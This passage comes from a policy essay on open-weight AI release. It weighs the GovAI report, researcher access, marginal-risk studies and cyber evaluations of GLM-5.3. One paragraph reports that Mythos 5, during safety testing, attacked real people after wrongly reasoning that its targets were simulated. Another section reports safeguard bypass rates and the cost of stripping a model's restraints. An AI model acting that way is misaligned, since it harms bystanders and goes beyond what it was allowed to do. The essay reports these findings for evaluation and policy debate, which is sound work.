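A safety bounty pays members of the public to report new ways of making a model misbehave. Nobody vets them beforehand, so of all GovAI's substitutes this comes closest to the openness of public weights. OpenAI's trial for ChatGPT offered prizes of $20,000 in service credits and drew more than 1,500 submissions. Few revealed problems that the company's own testers had missed, though OpenAI learned which attacks people tried most often. The trial doesn't show whether there was little left to find or whether black-box access kept outsiders from finding more.

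In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and watches how people use the model before each new step. The developer can lose customers if competitors don't wait, and everyone else gets the benefits later. Seger and colleagues also treat staged release as a test of whether the weights are safe to publish. If the developer has to add many safeguards between stages, publishing the weights would probably lead to misuse, because users could remove the safeguards.

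### Independence by permissions

Even with honest auditors and generous research programmes, developers would still influence which questions get asked. The GovAI report calls this problem "independence by permissions". Academics may be free to publish whatever they find, but they can investigate only what their access allows. A company can shape the research without changing any results by permitting questions about political bias but refusing access to a model's internals. Researchers may not even know what to request, since developers have little incentive to reveal everything they know or suspect about their models. Favouritism can also arise without bad intent, as when a laboratory with more applications than it can handle turns to people it already knows.

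To counter favouritism, Seger and colleagues propose a body drawn from several interested groups to decide who gets access and how much. They suggest that the government's new Frontier AI Taskforce might do this in Britain. This is a good answer, provided the body can make developers comply, but the proposal does not explain where that power would come from.

The taskforce, a candidate for allocating other people's access to models, became the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 and is now called the AI Security Institute. It also tests models itself, and in September 2026 it had difficulty getting access of its own. Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) that Anthropic had declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute before release, although similar American organisations had access. It was the first time the company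 had left the institute out of such tests. Later that month, Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that both companies might keep further models from it.

### The access outsiders received

The institute's work also shows how useful access without public weights can be. In July 2026, while the institute was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills, the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and analysed the model's actions and reasoning. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The institute published these findings in October, although they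 were unfavourable to the developer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a select few received early or privileged access. Some government institutes had seen models' written reasoning and internal documents, but grey-box and white-box access remained "highly limited". Companies took part voluntarily. Evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and usually worked under confidential contracts.

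Outside evaluators also have little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that the British institute and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

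The provider of a closed model can also change what researchers measure by quietly altering the model, which it can't do to a copy they have already downloaded. Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew a policy that had discreetly hampered researchers who used its new model, Claude Fable 5, to build competing AI models. The policy targeted competitors rather than safety researchers, but a researcher who got a poor result while it was in force might have blamed the model's ability.

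Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Three of the GovAI report's authors worked on this paper, and so did Rishi Bommasani, who co-led the Kapoor paper. Both groups seem to agree that audits need independent supervision, whatever they think about public weights. Accreditation would make it harder to hire a friendly auditor, but it wouldn't help an academic with an unusual research question get access.

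### Two staged releases

The GovAI report cites GPT-2 as a precedent for staged release, but that release was quite different from what the report recommends. From February to November 2019, OpenAI published four versions of increasing size, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. The public could download each one, so OpenAI couldn't withdraw a version once it was out, though it could delay the next. The report instead recommends giving access at each stage through an online service, which the developer can still shut down. During the GPT-2 release, OpenAI also gave partner institutions access to study the model's biases and find ways to detect its text. Kapoor and colleagues report that OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during the process.

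Anthropic's releases in 2026 were closer to the GovAI version, although the company varied who had access and what safeguards applied, rather than the size of the model. In April it sent Claude Mythos Preview to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). It limited access because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). In June it gave the public access to Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards, and kept Mythos restricted. By GovAI's test, the need for those safeguards is a reason not to publish the weights.

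The two staged releases had different results for research. OpenAI gave partners early access to GPT-2 in 2019, and everyone had the weights by the end of the year. GPT-2 is still on Kapoor and colleagues' list of models. Anthropic's second stage gave the public a product to use but didn't let outsiders examine the model's internals. Staged release can therefore give more people access without allowing new kinds of outside research, so a developer who relies on it would still need to offer a research API or something similar.

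### What researchers use instead

Many researchers now work with open-weight models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched about 21 million scientific articles and found roughly 157,000 that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. Among the 2026 papers, 87% of those that used several families of models included an open-weight one, compared with 44% of those that used a single family. The share of single-family papers that used OpenAI's GPT models fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in 2026.

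The count covers all of science and doesn't separate safety research from the rest. A study that used an open-weight model didn't necessarily need the weights, since the model may have been cheaper or better in the researcher's language. Papers that compare several model families also often include an open one for breadth. The figures therefore show how much research would have to change if open models disappeared, but not how much would become impossible.

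GovAI doesn't propose eliminating open models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* agrees that open models are easier to study for safety, and puts them only several months behind the leading closed ones. Casper and colleagues put the gap at six to twelve months. Researchers can therefore already study models about as capable as the previous year's best closed models. Holding back the most dangerous models would lengthen that delay, and how much this hindered safety research would depend on how long developers waited and what access they offered in the meantime.

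Researchers who use open weights still depend on a few companies to publish the next model. Among the papers in Dunivin's study that use only one model family, Alibaba's Qwen accounts for about half of the open-weight choices, while the share using Meta's Llama fell from 12% in 2025 to under 9% in 2026.

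## The dispute over how much danger open release adds

The losses described so far, in price competition, privacy and independent research, would be worth accepting if open release added a serious danger. Two early critiques, one by the blogger 1a3orn and the other by Kapoor and colleagues, argued that the GovAI report had not shown that open release did so.

### Following the citations

1a3orn (2023), in *Propaganda or Science*, looked up every source that the GovAI report cites on biological weapons and applied two tests. The first, substitution, is whether a language model provides information that people can't easily get elsewhere. There is no point in stopping a model from explaining gunpowder if an encyclopedia explains it too. The second is whether a lack of information is what stops attackers. The main obstacle to an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments control uranium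 rather than physics textbooks. If 99.9% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon lies in materials and laboratory work, a model that supplies all the missing knowledge removes only the remaining 0.1%.

None of the sources passed. The most important was an experiment in which students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named suitable pathogens and gave general advice on obtaining them. But no second group tried the same task with only a search engine, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbots made any difference. The GovAI report cites the experiment twice, and two of its other sources also rely on it, so one weak experiment looks like several pieces of evidence.

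The report also says GPT-4 could re-engineer known harmful compounds. In support of this, 1a3orn found only OpenAI's statement that the model had re-engineered some compounds "publicly available online", which if anything suggests that the internet already provided enough information. Anthropic issued its warning about biology after more than 150 hours of testing with experts, but did not publish the data. 1a3orn considers this some evidence, but too little to base policy on.

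The post overreaches in places. It says the GovAI report argues for a ban on powerful open models, which the report doesn't do. It also suggests that funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had supported GovAI and several of the cited researchers, may have shaped the findings. Shared funding is a reason to check the work carefully, but it doesn't show that a result is false. The experiment's lack of a control group is a serious fault regardless of who funded it.

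### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues turned a similar complaint into a general six-step method for assessing marginal risk. They define marginal risk as the risk that open models add beyond a stated baseline, such as closed models or existing technology like web search. They used the method to assess seven earlier studies of misuse, including the GovAI report's discussion of cyberattacks.

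| Step | Score | What they found in the GovAI report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the threat | Partial | A broad description of people using models to create malware, but no particular attackers |
| Establish the existing risk without open models | Absent | Nothing on how common or harmful such attacks already are |
| Establish the existing defences | Partial | Examples such as bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws, but little on how well they work |
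| Give evidence of marginal risk | Absent | No incident in which an open model helped create malware, and no comparison with closed models or the internet |
| Consider how easily defenders could respond | Partial | A short discussion that leaves out the use of language models for defence |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Absent | An admission that the offence-defence balance is tentative, but no analysis of it for cybersecurity |

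The GovAI report discussed the offence-defence balance at length, using the five factors described earlier, but in general terms. Of the seven studies Kapoor and colleagues assessed, only one, on sexual images of children, covered every step. They stress that an incomplete analysis need not be wrong, but it doesn't by itself show that open models increase the risk.

The burden of proof matters a great deal here. The framework's fourth step is to provide evidence that open models have contributed to real harm, or at least to compare them with other tools. A cautious developer might answer that incidents can appear only after publication, when nobody can recall the weights. The framework doesn't settle this, and Kapoor and colleagues say it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits or account for unforeseen dangers.

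They also applied the method themselves. In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk low for open models that search software for flaws. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had already produced many of them and defending against them seemed hard. In judging the software risk low, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. By 2026 both assumptions were in question.

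### Future models and present rules

Several readers of 1a3orn's post replied that the GovAI report concerns future models and doesn't call existing ones too risky, as a footnote makes clear, so weak evidence of danger from the chatbots of 2023 doesn't refute it. One reader argued that a model good enough to help cure cancer would probably also help someone make a biological weapon. One of the report's co-authors accepted the criticisms of the biology literature it cites and of how strongly it put its case.

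An employee of SecureBio, where two of the student experiment's authors worked, offered a different defence, that people in biosecurity often have evidence they think would be dangerous to publish, such as a realistic route to a weapon. The employee admitted that someone who has misread secret evidence is still wrong, and wanted a follow-up study with a control group. 1a3orn replied that anyone who wants laws passed on the basis of secret information must be above reproach in everything they do show, and should pay critics to work with them.

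1a3orn gave a sharper answer about future models, arguing that if the footnote is taken literally, the report's first recommendation comes close to "don't release a model if the risks outweigh the benefits", which nobody disputes. Yet the report also recommends that standards bodies and governments begin specific work soon, even though it places the risks in an indefinite future.

There is a reasonable case for preparing standards early, because a government that starts writing them when a dangerous model appears will finish too late. But preparation also has drawbacks, and 1a3orn doubted that a rule introduced as temporary would ever be relaxed. How much preparation makes sense depends on how likely the danger is and how soon it will arrive, and the report's biology citations offered little evidence about either.

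### Better experiments

Later researchers made the comparison that 1a3orn had asked for. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 that tested the first of 1a3orn's two questions and found that language models were not significantly better than the internet for finding the information needed for a biological attack. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, also tested the second question by sending people into a laboratory.

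In a randomized trial, 153 novices worked with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. They attempted tasks that together represented part of the work of making a virus. About 5% of those with AI completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

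This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. So few people in either group finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. In a pooled estimate, the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the rate without AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also left out people with laboratory training, who might gain more, and models have improved a great deal since.

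Even a clear gain in skill would not be enough to estimate how many people a model might kill. Luca Righetti's GovAI paper *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) breaks the step from test results to a risk estimate into three parts: how many more people could make a weapon, how many of them would try, and how much damage they would do. The second is the hardest to estimate because very few people have ever attempted such an attack. Still, a reader who disagrees with the final estimate can see which number to dispute, which GovAI's 2023 report did not allow.

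OpenAI tested the risk of publishing weights more directly. Before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers acted as a well-funded, expert attacker and fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. Compared with other open models, it offered at most a slight advance in biology. OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish.

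This is close to what Seger and colleagues recommended, since it measures what a model can do after someone tampers with it. It also meets the demand for a baseline. But the company was judging its own product, and a fine-tuning method invented later will work on weights that are already published.

### How far behind are open models?

Cybersecurity is easier to study than biology because researchers can run complete attacks on simulated targets without endangering anyone. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open models with earlier closed ones and treats the difference in release dates as the open models' lag.

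On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In the institute's simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open models released from January to September 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, also found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills matched those of a closed model from February 2026 and were well below those of the strongest closed models.

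AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it used only a few simulations, none with defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI also made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It warned that it couldn't tell from the estimate whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, a question that was answered within weeks.

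### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had deliberately trained the model to find software vulnerabilities. It held back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then published them under a licence that allows almost any use.

On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported Anthropic's own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could carry out a sophisticated attack from start to finish without human help. Vonk (2026) gives the figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to exploit known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. On a second test,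 of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4%, Mythos Preview in 6% and GLM-5.2 in none.

The first result is more convincing, since the difference on the second test, six successes in 410 attempts, could easily be chance. Anthropic takes the rise from zero on that test as a sign that the model crossed a threshold, but a few successes are weak evidence for that. Both tests still suggest that an ability Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release in April could be downloaded by early autumn.

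Fasano and colleagues put more emphasis on safeguards. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models they tested. This difference matters for attackers who use a model unmodified, but much less for those willing to alter the weights, since Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's restraints at about $1,200. Stronger refusals would have delayed them only a little, so the underlying complaint is that Z.ai published weights with these abilities at all.

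Nathan Lambert, a researcher who studies open models, replied on 6 October. He noted that more than a month after release nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert looked for harm, which is closer to what Kapoor and colleagues' fourth step requires than Anthropic's measurements of what the model can do. But a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, so the lack of attributed attacks is only mildly reassuring.

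### When another developer publishes anyway

The GovAI report barely addresses what one developer's restraint achieves if another publishes similar weights a few months later. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that the security agencies of five allied English-speaking countries had already accepted by June that they could no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. The Next Web adds that restricting one category of capable model only takes the ability away from "the people who follow the rules".

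One answer is that restraint gives defenders time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and Fasano and colleagues report that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived. The benefit would have been smaller if Anthropic had published the weights in April. Its size depends on how many of those flaws the defenders repaired and how many users installed the repairs. In biology a few months would probably help less, since vaccines and other defences can take years.

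A developer might also argue that publishing does no further harm once a rival has released something equally dangerous. This can be sound in a single case, and it fits the GovAI report's wording that some models are too risky to open-source "at least initially", but it is less safe as a general rule. If each new release could be 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous model already available, ten releases could raise the danger to about 2.6 times its original level, although no single release would add much. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to ask what the whole field should do was meant to prevent this, but it gives a developer no way to make rivals cooperate.

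Rivals may be less indifferent than this argument assumes. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons. Z.ai also kept GLM-5.3's most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that policy analysts thought Beijing might soon tighten its rules. A two-week delay is a small restraint, but it suggests that a norm can spread beyond the companies that started it.

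### Do restrictions hinder defenders?

Defenders and attackers often make the same requests. A programmer who asks a model to find flaws in code may want to repair them or exploit them, and Kapoor and colleagues note that the operator of a closed service has trouble telling the two apart. If the operator refuses both, defenders lose the model's help in fixing flaws.

After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish open models, could not get American models to help it deal with the breach, so it used GLM-5.2, according to Axios. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls the incident an argument against a "walled garden", especially because the break-in involved OpenAI's models, during an internal test of hacking skills, and no open weights.

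The case shows that safeguards on closed models can fail the people they are supposed to protect. But an attacker can download GLM-5.2 too, so the case doesn't show that open release helps defenders more than attackers overall. Instead of releasing a model openly, a company could approve trusted security teams in advance and relax its safeguards for them, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do. But a small firm may not think to apply until somebody has broken in, and by then it needs help within hours.

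### Anthropic and its critics

Anthropic did not sign the July 2026 letter in support of open weights, though most of the industry did. In a statement explaining why, Dario Amodei denied ever advocating a ban. He wrote that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect American AI firms from competition without stopping criminals. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also called for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and action against companies that train models on a rival's answers on an industrial scale.

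Amodei rejects the letter's assertion that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks it at least as likely to help attackers more. The main example is biology, where a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly while the defence takes years. Amodei wants to settle such questions with tests rather than assumptions, and concedes that the tests would have to be global and include China.

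The testing proposal applies the same rule to everyone, but it would probably affect open developers more. A company whose closed model fails can add safeguards to its service and try again, while an open model with the same abilities might never pass. Under GovAI's reasoning, this would be the correct result because the open model is harder to control, but it would also benefit companies that sell closed models.

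Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic also sells to the American government, so its objection is to the wrong state having powerful AI. Mishcon de Reya considers that a matter of national policy rather than safety. The Next Web accuses Anthropic of inconsistency. When the US government restricted two of its models in June, Anthropic protested that the ability in question was widely available elsewhere. Defenders of open weights make much the same argument. The charge is partly fair, but Anthropic can consistently object to one order and want every developer to face the same tests.

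The letter's signatories had interests too, most plainly the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, Meta and Google also signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). OpenAI signed too, days after Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had listed it with Anthropic as an opponent of open models. Z.ai was promoting its own product when it said GLM-5.3 helps defenders. In this dispute, only AISI's and CAISI's measurements come from bodies that don't sell models or chips, and both belong to governments that want their countries to stay ahead in AI.
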